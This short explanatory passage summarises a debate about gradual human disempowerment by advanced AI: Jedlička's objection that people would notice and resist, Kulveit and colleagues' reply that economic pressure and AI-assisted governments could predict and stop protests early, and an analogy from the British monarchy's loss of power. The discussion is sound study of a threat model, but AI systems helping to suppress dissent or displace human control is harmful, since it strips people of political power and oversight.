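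Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, but people also interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could even turn out wrong because it provoked resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic pressure could weaken resistance, and that a government with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them early. Jedlička gives good reasons to think disempowerment is not inevitable, but does not show that resistance would succeed.

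The British monarchy gives some support to both sides. The government still collects taxes in the king's name although he has almost no say in them, so a role can survive long after it loses its power. But kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded in 1649. People whose incomes and public services kept improving might be slower to object to losing theirs.
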